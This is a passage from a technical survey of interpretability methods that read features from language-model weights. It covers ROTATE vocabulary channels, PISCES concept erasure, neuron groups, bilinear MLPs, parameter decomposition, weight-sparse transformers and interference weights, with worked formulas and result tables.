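Some of the difference may come from the models. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a model represent more features while keeping its activations sparse, but they did not test this against a model with ungated neurons. The layers may matter too, since the clearest polysemantic neurons in Pythia came from early layers. A direct test would record what activates the 200 neurons that handle verb agreement in Llama, across billions of tokens of ordinary text and over the neurons' whole range of activations.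 If most of them responded only to grammatical number, the two bodies of evidence would conflict. If they also responded to unrelated phrases, a label learned from the agreement task would fail on other text.

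## Ways to separate the features in a weight vector

Testing a neuron on one feature at a time requires a list of candidate features, which a read vector does not provide. The vector (3, 1), for example, is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1) but also of (2, 2) and (1, −1), and there is no reason to prefer either sum based on the vector alone. Any method that separates a mixture therefore needs other information, such as the vocabulary, the model's activations on text, or the other weights in the layer. How far to trust the resulting parts depends mostly on that information.

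### Directions that favour a few tokens

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use the vocabulary. Their method, ROTATE, takes one weight vector w from an MLP neuron and the output vectors of all tokens, and does not run the model on any text. It assumes that a direction for a single concept has large dot products with a few related tokens and small ones with all the others. Kurtosis measures how far a set of scores has this shape:

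Kurt(z) = average of ((z_i − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z_i is the score of token i in the vector's vocabulary projection, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 0. If a vector gives 10 of 1,000 tokens a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, the kurtosis is 95. Adding a second vector that does the same for 10 other tokens lowers the kurtosis to 45. Mixing concepts tends to reduce kurtosis, so ROTATE tries to undo the mixing by raising the kurtosis.

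Earlier researchers identified neurons in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B whose write vectors promote a single concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95 percent in OLMo 7B. In OLMo 2 7B, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on. But high kurtosis does not guarantee a concept, because some tokens get so little training that their vectors have extreme lengths, which also produces high kurtosis. ROTATE has to exclude these tokens from the start.

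The search looks for a vector v of the same length as w that minimizes

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where z is now the vocabulary projection of v. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalizes turning away from w, and λ sets the balance. ROTATE obtains v by reflecting w, using a vector h that gradient descent adjusts:

v = w − 2 (h · w) h / |h|²

Reflecting w = (1, 0) using h = (1, −1) gives v = (0, 1). Setting h = w − v reflects w onto any other vector v of the same length, so a single reflection is enough, despite the method's name. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues found practically no difference when they combined two reflections into a true rotation.

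The result is called a vocabulary channel. Repeating the search unchanged mostly leads back to the same direction, so after each run ROTATE zeroes the scores of the tokens that stand out and starts again from the original w. After 50 runs it has 50 channels. For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B has gate channels for "ride" and "platform", which open the gate, and one for "school", which closes it.

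The channels add up to a vector whose cosine with w is above 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the loss keeps every channel somewhat close to w. Fifty vectors that each had a cosine of 0.4 with w, but otherwise pointed in unrelated directions, would also add up to a vector whose cosine with w is 0.95.

A similar doubt applies to a check on 20 neurons, in which Avrahamy and colleagues took each channel's top 50 tokens and looked up their ranks in the plain vocabulary projection of w. About 97 percent were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They conclude that ROTATE finds tokens that the plain projection misses. But tokens unrelated to w would also have a median rank near the middle, so the case for the channels depends on how well they predict the neuron's behaviour.

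### Testing the channels on text

For the main test, a language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most. It then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 neutral ones. A channel passed if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the first set. Avrahamy and colleagues call the share of channels that pass faithfulness. They compared ROTATE with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that had large dot products with the same gate vectors:

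| Model and layer | ROTATE | SAE features, described the same way | SAE features, existing descriptions | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

ROTATE did best in every layer, although more than half of its channels in Gemma failed. Part of its lead may come from the texts used for the descriptions. Because the loss keeps channels close to w, texts that activate a channel also tend to activate the neuron, which gives descriptions based on those texts an advantage. Descriptions based only on the tokens would show how much the channels' vocabulary contributes.

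A simpler method repeatedly takes the top 50 tokens of w's own projection and masks them. It scored only 0.10 on 20 Gemma neurons, so the search for high kurtosis improves on plain decoding.

A second test checked whether the channels cover what the neuron does. Given texts that strongly activate a neuron, a language model had to pick the description of the best-matching channel from five descriptions, four of which belonged to other neurons. It was right 49 to 60 percent of the time with ROTATE and 36 to 49 percent with SAE features, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

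Avrahamy and colleagues also removed channels from the gate vector. With v scaled to length 1, the new vector is

w − (w · v) v

Suppose w = (1, 1) has the channels (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the input is x = (3, 0.5). The dot product is 3.5. It falls to 0.5 without the first channel but only to 3 without the second. The experiment assigned each text to the channel that had the largest dot product with its stream vector. Removing a channel brought the activation close to zero on that channel's texts but left it nearly unchanged on other channels' texts. Some of this contrast follows from how the texts were assigned, because removing a channel v lowers the dot product by (w · v)(v · x), and v · x is largest for the text's own channel. The size of the contrast still suggests that different channels respond to different inputs.

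For write vectors, the researchers inserted the vector into the model in place of a token and let it continue the text. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent in the continuations. Removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 percent more frequent on average.

The channels are most useful for describing what a neuron does at moderate activations. On 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, Avrahamy and colleagues compared descriptions built from channels with descriptions that other researchers had optimized on the strongest activations. For texts ranked 100 to 500 by activation, a language model judge picked the channel descriptions 63 to 69 percent of the time. On the strongest activations, a simpler baseline that combined top texts with the plain vocabulary projection did about as well as ROTATE. The "prime factors" neuron fits this pattern,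 since its 20 strongest activations showed almost nothing else that it responds to.

The main tests cover 100 random neurons per layer, in two layers of each of two models. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers they expected to match the vocabulary well. In other layers, faithfulness was between 0.43 and 0.50. ROTATE also finds only concepts that show up as groups of tokens. It would miss features for a token's position, for example, and it can't explain entropy neurons, which write in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero.

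### Borrowing the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns candidate features from activations, and these features need not correspond to tokens. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE to separate the features in write vectors. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its write vectors, so an SAE trained on those outputs can also be applied to each write vector separately. The paper's method, PISCES, multiplies the vector by the SAE's encoder matrix, which gives one number per feature.

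To erase a concept, PISCES first projects the SAE's decoder columns onto the vocabulary and selects features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens concern the concept. The researchers check this selection by hand. PISCES then finds the write vectors in which these features are strongest, changes the features' values to negative numbers, and rebuilds the vectors with the decoder. It leaves all other write vectors unchanged because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error, and many such errors together can damage the model.

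Gur-Arieh and colleagues used PISCES to erase eleven concepts from the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on questions about an erased concept fell to 7.7 percent of its original value, while accuracy on similar subjects stayed at 87.6 percent. They then trained the model further on texts that discussed the concept but did not contain the answers. Accuracy recovered to 65.4 percent of the original, compared with at least 93 percent for the four competing methods. How well PISCES can separate a concept depends on whether the SAE has clear features for it. The method worked well for golf and baseball, which had such features, and less well for uranium, which did not.

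*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts PISCES with methods that mainly suppress unwanted outputs. However, *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) says PISCES targets output suppression. The paper leaves it out of the main comparison because it performed poorly on multiple-choice questions, where a model only has to recognize the right answer. The poor performance makes sense because PISCES changes the write vectors, which affect what the neurons add to the stream, but leaves the read vectors, which detect the concept, unchanged.

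A read vector's dot products with the SAE's decoder columns show which features it detects, because the decoder columns are the features' patterns. The earlier SAE has decoder columns (1, 0) and (1, 1) and encoder rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). A neuron with the read vector w = (1, 0) has dot products of 1 and 1 with the decoder columns, so it responds equally to both features. Its dot products with the encoder rows are 1 and 0, which wrongly suggests that it detects only the first feature.

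The encoder is the right choice for separating the features in a write vector. If the write vector is u = (1, 1), its dot products with the encoder rows are 0 and 1, so the neuron adds only the second feature.

The choice between encoder and decoder vectors matters for the comparison with ROTATE. Avrahamy and colleagues adapted the procedure to gate vectors. Their main text describes dot products with the SAE's encoder vectors, but their appendix refers to its output projection matrix. If they used the encoder, the SAE baseline may have been weaker than necessary, and a test with decoder columns would be fairer.

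### Groups of neurons that activate together

If a concept is spread over several neurons, separating each neuron's weights is only half the job, because one also has to find out which neurons belong together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for such groups in an MLP layer's activations. They run the model on text and collect the activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. Then they approximate it as a product:

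A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group of neurons, with a positive or negative coefficient for each member. Each column of Y lists how strongly each group is present at one token, as a non-negative number. To keep the groups small, the method sets all but the largest coefficients in each column of Z to zero.

Suppose three neurons have the activations (2, 2, 0) on one token, (0, 3, 3) on a second and (2, 5, 3) on a third. These can be split into two groups, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The first token contains the first group at strength 2, the second contains the second group at strength 3, and the third contains both at those strengths. The middle neuron is polysemantic on its own because it belongs to both groups, but each group represents a single feature.

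To map a group z back to the residual stream, one adds up the neurons' write vectors with the group's coefficients:

f = Σ z_j u_j

The result is the direction that the group writes. There is no equally simple formula for what the group reads, because each neuron applies its nonlinear function before the sum. Shafran and colleagues describe what it reads by using Y to find the texts in which the group is strongest.

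They found 100 to 400 groups per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model described each group's concept and wrote sentences with and without it. More than three quarters of the groups matched the sentences with the concept better than those without it. That is a low bar, but the groups scored about as well as large published SAEs and better than small SAEs trained on the same data.

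The groups did better at steering, where they outperformed both SAE features and differences of means when each feature was tested at its best setting. Shafran and colleagues amplified a group while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and a language model rated whether the text was about the concept and still fluent. Groups for the days of the week shared a core of neurons and differed in a few others, which promoted one day or suppressed another. Such sharing would explain why single neurons often respond to a family of related concepts.

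Suslik and colleagues later used such groups to erase 18 concepts from the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on open questions about the erased concept fell from 67 to 11 percent, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only from 84 to 44 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. The groups evidently include neurons that the model needs for a concept. Removing their directions also damaged related knowledge, lowering accuracy on open questions about similar subjects from 79 to 53 percent.

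Also editing the embeddings of concept-related tokens lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the concept to 29 percent, so even perfectly separating the features in the MLP's weight vectors would miss some of what the model stores about a concept.

### Layers without a separate nonlinear function

The nonlinear function is the main obstacle to reading an MLP's behaviour from its weights. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) describes the function's effect as a list of multipliers, one per neuron, each equal to the neuron's activation divided by its pre-activation. With ReLU, pre-activations of (3, −2) become (3, 0), so the multipliers are 1 and 0. Another input might give pre-activations of (−3, 2), with multipliers of 0 and 1. Because the multipliers depend on the input, one has to run the model to find them, and the weights alone don't show which features the layer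 produces.

A bilinear MLP avoids this by using gated neurons without Swish. The activation is simply the product of two dot products, (g · x)(w · x), where g is the gate vector and w the linear-input vector. Now choose a direction r in the layer's output, such as a token's output vector. The dot product of r with the layer's output is

y = Σ (r · u_j)(g_j · x)(w_j · x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ (r · u_j) g_j w_jᵀ

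The matrix Q depends only on the weights, and it summarizes everything that this output reads from the stream. Averaging Q with its transpose leaves y unchanged and gives a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors e_k, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then split y into separate terms:

y = Σ λ_k (e_k · x)²

An eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue λ_k raises the output, and one with a large negative eigenvalue lowers it. For a single neuron with g = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and r · u = 1, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. These are the sum and difference directions that described a double-checking neuron. Eigenvectors also provide such directions for a whole layer. If Llama 3.1 8B had bilinear MLPs, an output could depend on all 14,336 neurons of a layer but would have at most 4,096 eigenvectors.

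In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) applied this to toy tasks, image classifiers and small language models. They found that a few eigenvectors often account for most of an output, and that many of the eigenvectors are interpretable. They also used the eigenvectors to construct images that fool a classifier, which shows that these directions affect its decisions.

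Eigenvectors have some of the same weaknesses as the singular vectors of a query-key product. They are at right angles even when the features are not, and they are not uniquely determined when their eigenvalues are equal. Each term also squares the dot product with its eigenvector, which discards the sign, so the term responds equally to a direction and its opposite.

One also has to choose the output feature r. This is easy for the final scores, but in a middle layer r usually has to come from another method, such as an SAE. The larger practical limit is that the formula is exact only for models without Swish or a similar activation function, and most current language models use one.

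### Splitting a whole matrix into read and write directions

Parameter decomposition works on existing models and treats a whole matrix at once. It writes the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ p_c q_cᵀ, and so Wx = Σ (q_c · x) p_c

Each part has rank one, which means that it reads a single direction q_c and writes a single direction p_c. Unlike an MLP neuron, the part has no nonlinear function between reading and writing. A singular value decomposition has this form too, but it never has more parts than the matrix has dimensions. Consider a matrix that stores three features in two dimensions:

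W = (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0, 0) + (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1, 0) + (−1, −1)ᵀ(0, 0, 1)

In this three-part form, each part handles one feature, so an input with a single active feature needs only one part. The singular value decomposition of the same matrix has two parts. One takes the input's dot product with the direction (1, 1, −2) and the other with (1, −1, 0), so the first feature alone activates both. The three-part form is longer overall but gives a shorter description of what happens on each input. Parameter decomposition searches for this kind of description.

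Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They train a set of components that must add up to the original weights. On each input, the method estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only the top few, and requires the model's output to stay the same. Another penalty favours low-rank components. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including one with features in superposition, but it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

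Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses parts of exactly rank one. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) train small functions that predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every part on every input. They then multiply each part by

m = g + (1 − g) s

where s is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 may have any strength from zero to full. Training requires the output to stay nearly unchanged whatever the random numbers are, and a penalty keeps the importances low.

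Random strengths expose useless parts that cancel each other. Suppose two such parts are exact opposites, so that together they add nothing. Removing both would not change the output, so they would pass a test that only removes parts completely. With random strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, they no longer cancel, and the output changes. Training therefore pushes such pairs out of the decomposition unless it counts them as important.

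This version recovered the mechanisms of toy models more accurately and worked on slightly larger ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to transformers. In a toy model, it recovered the two steps of an induction head, and in GPT-2 Small it located parts connected with golf and basketball. The toy results are stronger evidence because the researchers knew the correct mechanisms in advance. Finding a few recognizable parts in GPT-2 Small does not show that the rest of the decomposition is equally meaningful.

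*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) raises the more general concern that a learned decomposition may reflect the pressures of its own training instead of the model's computation. Heimersheim helped develop the first of these methods. The paper's alternative is to study models whose original weights are already simple enough to interpret.

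### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. During training, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the others to zero. About 99 percent of the weights are zero in the model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later tested, which was trained on Python code.

Rotating the residual stream and the weights together makes no difference in an ordinary transformer, but it would destroy the zeros in sparse weights. For example, turning (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has no zeros. A limit on the number of nonzero weights therefore makes the choice of coordinates matter, and it encourages features to align with the stream's coordinates during training. A neuron that reads nine coordinates is also much easier to inspect than one that reads thousands.

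To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance on that task. The remaining circuits were often small enough to follow by hand, with neurons and coordinates that corresponded to recognizable concepts. But sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

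Drori (2026) objects in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that these small circuits may not work the way the full model does. Circuits are selected for good performance, and more than one mechanism can perform well. Suppose three neurons add 3, −3 and 2 to the score of the right answer. A search for the smallest adequate circuit could keep only the first neuron and get a score of 3. In the full model, the second neuron cancels the first, so the third decides the answer. The small circuit would be easy to understand and give the right answer, but it would wrongly credit the first neuron for the full model's answer.

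Drori's objection is about the pruning and does not settle whether the weights of sparse models are interpretable. He also trained a sparse model and a dense model that are useful for testing this. Both have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim remove a single MLP weight and leave the rest of the model intact, rather than pruning it. They ask which inputs the weight matters for and whether a short rule can predict those inputs.

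First, they run the model on text with and without the weight and record how much the predictions change at each token. They give the most affected passages to a language model, which writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule, for instance, checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". To score a rule, they restore the weight only at tokens where the rule holds, and then only at tokens where it does not:

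recovery = share of the weight's effect on the loss that returns when the rule holds

inverse = share that returns when the rule does not hold

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight restored only where the rule holds, the loss is 0.0001 above the original, so recovery is 0.9. With the weight restored everywhere else instead, the loss is 0.0008 above the original, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. The rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds for at most half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that always held would get a perfect score of 1 without explaining anything.

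They then tested each weight's best rule on new text. The strictest measure, which they call robust, uses ten further samples of text and counts a weight only if its average score passes and is reliably above a baseline for uninterpretable weights. The percentages refer to nonzero weights:

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
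| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The best comparison is between Drori's two models, because the others differ in training data and architecture as well as in sparsity. In Drori's models, sparse training raised the robust share from 1.5 to 9.6 percent. The absolute numbers are less certain, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

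The gap exists partly because individual weights affect the loss more in sparse models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models were robustly interpretable. The dense models had hardly any weights with effects that large, and Pythia had none in the sample. When an effect is tiny, noise can determine whether a rule passes. In Pythia, only 47 percent of the variation in scores between weights reflected stable differences, compared with 85 to 90 percent in the sparse models.

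In one case study, a neuron in the sparse code model responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of the rules for these weights cover single digits, and others cover two or three digits. The label "detects numbers" would be correct for the whole neuron but would omit the distinction by length. The separate entries of this neuron's read vector correspond to separate features, which the other methods have to recover from dense vectors.

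Most weights in the sparse models still have no robust explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim think their figures are a lower bound, because the rules mostly test one token or its immediate neighbours and cannot easily express a condition like "this phrase refers to a person". They also note that a rule shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

They argue that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable if the zeros are included. But by that count, any model with 99 percent zeros would be at least 99 percent interpretable, however obscure its remaining weights were. The share of nonzero weights that are interpretable is more informative.

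A read vector in a dense model could point exactly along one feature and still fail the test on every entry, because each entry is a weight that connects the neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream, and that coordinate need not mean anything by itself. The low figures for dense models therefore do not show that their read vectors are uninterpretable.

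## Large dot products that play no useful part

Even if a researcher has correctly separated every read and write vector in a model into features, the connections between those features can be misleading. Researchers check whether one feature feeds another by computing the virtual weight between them, which, as for pairs of neurons, is the dot product of the first feature's write vector u with the second's read vector w. But u and w may overlap only because the residual stream has too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal.

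### Accidental overlap

Suppose five features share two dimensions. Their write vectors have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, and a later layer has one detector for each feature, whose read vector equals that feature's write vector. To pass on every feature separately, the model would need a virtual weight of 1 from each feature to its own detector and 0 to the other four. The actual weights are the cosines of the angles between the vectors, which are 1 for the feature's own detector, 0.31 for the two neighbouring detectors and −0.81 for the other two. No other choice of vectors in two dimensions gives the required weights, because the 5 × 5 matrix of those weights has rank 5 and two dimensions allow a rank of at most 2.

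If a ReLU detector has a bias of −0.5 and a weight of 0.31 on a neighbouring feature, that feature alone at strength 1 has no effect on the output, because 0.31 − 0.5 is negative and the ReLU returns zero. A useful connection elsewhere in the same model might have a weight of only 0.2, so sorting the connections by size would rank the useless one above it.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies such accidental connections, which it calls interference weights. It reuses the toy model of superposition, whose output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The matrix WᵀW contains the virtual weights from every input feature to every output feature, and the model only has to copy each feature from input to output.

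They trained this model twice from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. A connection that appears in only one of two training runs is therefore suspect, although checking this in a language model requires matching the features of two models.

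There are at least two ways to define interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between the actual weights and the ideal weights of a model that had room for every feature, so a single weight can be partly useful and partly interference. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss. The second definition is easier to apply to a trained model because nobody knows what the ideal weights would be.

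In the copying model, the useful weights were mostly larger than the others, so a size cutoff would nearly have separated the two groups. An earlier study of a real one-layer language model had found more overlap, for example in the output weights of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, which they trained on a random sparse circuit instead of copying. The overlap did not persist when they trained the model to convergence. They describe all these results as preliminary and ask readers to hold them with low confidence.

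One of their experiments suggests that some large useless weights come from features that never occur together. They divided 200 features into two sets that were never active at the same time. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set and included very large negative values. When a feature in one set is active, a negative weight between it and a feature in the other set only pushes the absent feature's output further below zero, and the ReLU turns any negative output into zero, which is the correct value. The weight can therefore become large during training without raising the loss, whereas a positive weight can raise the loss by activating the absent feature's output.

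### Counting only features that are active together

One can find out which connections are used by running the model on text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how active the first feature is when the second is active. In one version, this measure is the first feature's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to the second feature's activation. A virtual weight of 3 becomes 0 if its two features are never active on the same token, and a virtual weight of 0.5 becomes 1 if the average is 2.

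In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that these weights were interference but did not measure whether they helped the model.

The adjustment misses connections that suppress features. If the first feature keeps the second one inactive, the two will rarely be active together, so the adjusted weight will be close to zero even though the connection is useful. The adjusted values also depend on the choice of text.

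### A small transformer as 331 million weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measured what virtual weights do in a trained transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters, with one layer, a 256-dimensional stream, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalization or biases, so its virtual weights are exact products of its matrices and do not depend on the input.

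Because single neurons may be polysemantic, they replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added the transcoder's error back separately. They then calculated a weight for every pair of endpoints. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, which gives the following counts:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to output score, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to output score, through attention | 83.9 million |
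| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 million |
| Feature to output score | 16.8 million |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters, so the weights can't all be independent. In 256 dimensions, even an embedding that pointed in a random direction would typically have a cosine above 0.2 with its best match among 4,096 output vectors, so every token should have some strong connections that mean nothing.

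Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each token's score, and Var_p is the variance of those numbers when each token counts according to its predicted probability. A variance is appropriate because adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. If the weight w affects only one token's score, the formula becomes

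effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p (1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the token's probability. Suppose s = 1. A weight of 3 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 contributes ½ × 9 × 0.0001 = 0.00045. A weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.3 contributes ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105, more than 200 times as much. A large weight can thus be ineffective if the rest of the model makes its token very unlikely.

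Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For a weight that affects one token's score, removal changes the loss by

log(1 − p (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if that token comes next

and by the logarithm alone if another token comes next. With w = 1, s = 1 and p = 0.3, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when the promoted token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 when it does not. The weight is helpful if the token comes next more than 21 percent of the time.

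### "IN" and "utions"

The training text includes academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the neurotransmitter name ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Of the three routes to the output, the direct route gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This weight can therefore only increase the loss on the training text. The harm is small because other routes through the model lower the score of "utions", and the weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

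Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals. This ranking differs so much from the ranking by weight partly because the weights vary little in size. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, whereas the median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the highest.

The largest weights are sometimes helpful. The transcoder has a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights suppress pieces of European words. These weights all help, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes their order. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights promote Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful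 weights still rank among the most effective. The size of the weights does not distinguish this feature from the Chinese one.

A read vector can be misleading in the same way. One feature activates strongly only on line breaks within repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. But position also affects the feature through attention, and this effect almost exactly cancels the direct one. Together, the two effects supply at most about 30 percent of the input required to activate the feature.

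Attention to earlier code such as "public" activates the feature. Line breaks and other kinds of white space both receive this input, and the feature distinguishes line breaks mainly through strongly negative direct weights on the other kinds, which keep it inactive there. A researcher who looked for the tokens most aligned with the feature's read vector would have missed this, but the effectiveness ranking put the negative weights near the top.

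### What remains after pruning

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective virtual weights and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70 percent of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms. An increase of that size lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 1 percent. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Choosing which weights to remove by their size instead raised the loss much more.

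Ineffective weights are therefore plentiful and easy to remove. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful. In a sample of 1,111, the most effective helpful weight in each type of connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. But many helpful and many harmful weights were moderately effective, and these could not be told apart by their effectiveness.

The expanded model performs much worse at 99 percent pruning, when it has about as many weights as the original has parameters. To see whether a better ranking could help, Turner and colleagues measured how helpful 7,765 random weights were over a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6 percent helped on average and 12.7 percent had no effect. The model is thus still dense when described with these tokens and features.

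The 47.6 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because most effects are tiny and nearly symmetric around zero, so even meaningless weights could split about evenly into helpful and harmful. But counting only weights whose confidence interval excludes zero still leaves tens of percent. Keeping about 2.4 percent of the weights would preserve 90 percent of the total helpfulness in the sample, and keeping 13.6 percent would preserve 99 percent. These estimates add up effects measured one weight at a time, so they ignore the combined effect of removing many weights at once. Even 2.4 percent of 331 million is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model.

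Turner and colleagues attribute the problem more to the choice of components than to the ranking. Perhaps the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, so that a few connections between groups could replace thousands between single tokens. They also found several polysemantic features in their transcoder. They expect the components that parameter decomposition finds to interfere in the same way, because those also communicate through the residual stream. Weight-sparse training avoids some of this difficulty but changes the model.

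The "utions" case is convincing because tokens are known units, so an error in the transcoder cannot explain it. It is less certain how common such cases are, because the model trained on only about 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling at the end. Longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights.

### Describing features without text

Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness takes hundreds of millions of tokens. The opposite approach uses no text collection and accepts only very large weights. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this with WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features in terms of tokens. WeightLens is meant to avoid depending on a particular dataset, or on a second language model to write the descriptions.

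WeightLens first takes the dot product of a feature's read vector with every token's embedding. A token becomes a candidate if its dot product is at least 4 standard deviations above the average in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. WeightLens then calculates the virtual weights to the feature from all features in earlier layers. If one of these weights is at least 3 standard deviations above average, the earlier feature's tokens also become candidates. Finally, WeightLens runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps the tokens that activate the feature.

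This last step uses activations, though only on single tokens, and it is necessary. For example, a feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to the word "all", but the embeddings that best match its read vector are those of "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of these tokens activates it. The second step gives the right answer, because the feature has a very strong virtual weight from a feature in layer 18 whose read vector does match "all", "All" and "ALL".

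Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the descriptions with two sets based on texts that activate the features. One came from the public website Neuronpedia and the other from a method called MaxAct*. Averaging the published scores for ten layers of Gemma gives:

| Measure | WeightLens | MaxAct* | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
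| Purity | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Clarity is high if text written to fit the description activates the feature. Responsiveness is high if ordinary text that fits the description activates the feature more than other text does, and purity is high if little else activates it. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's activation changes the model's output as the description predicts. Every method did badly on faithfulness.

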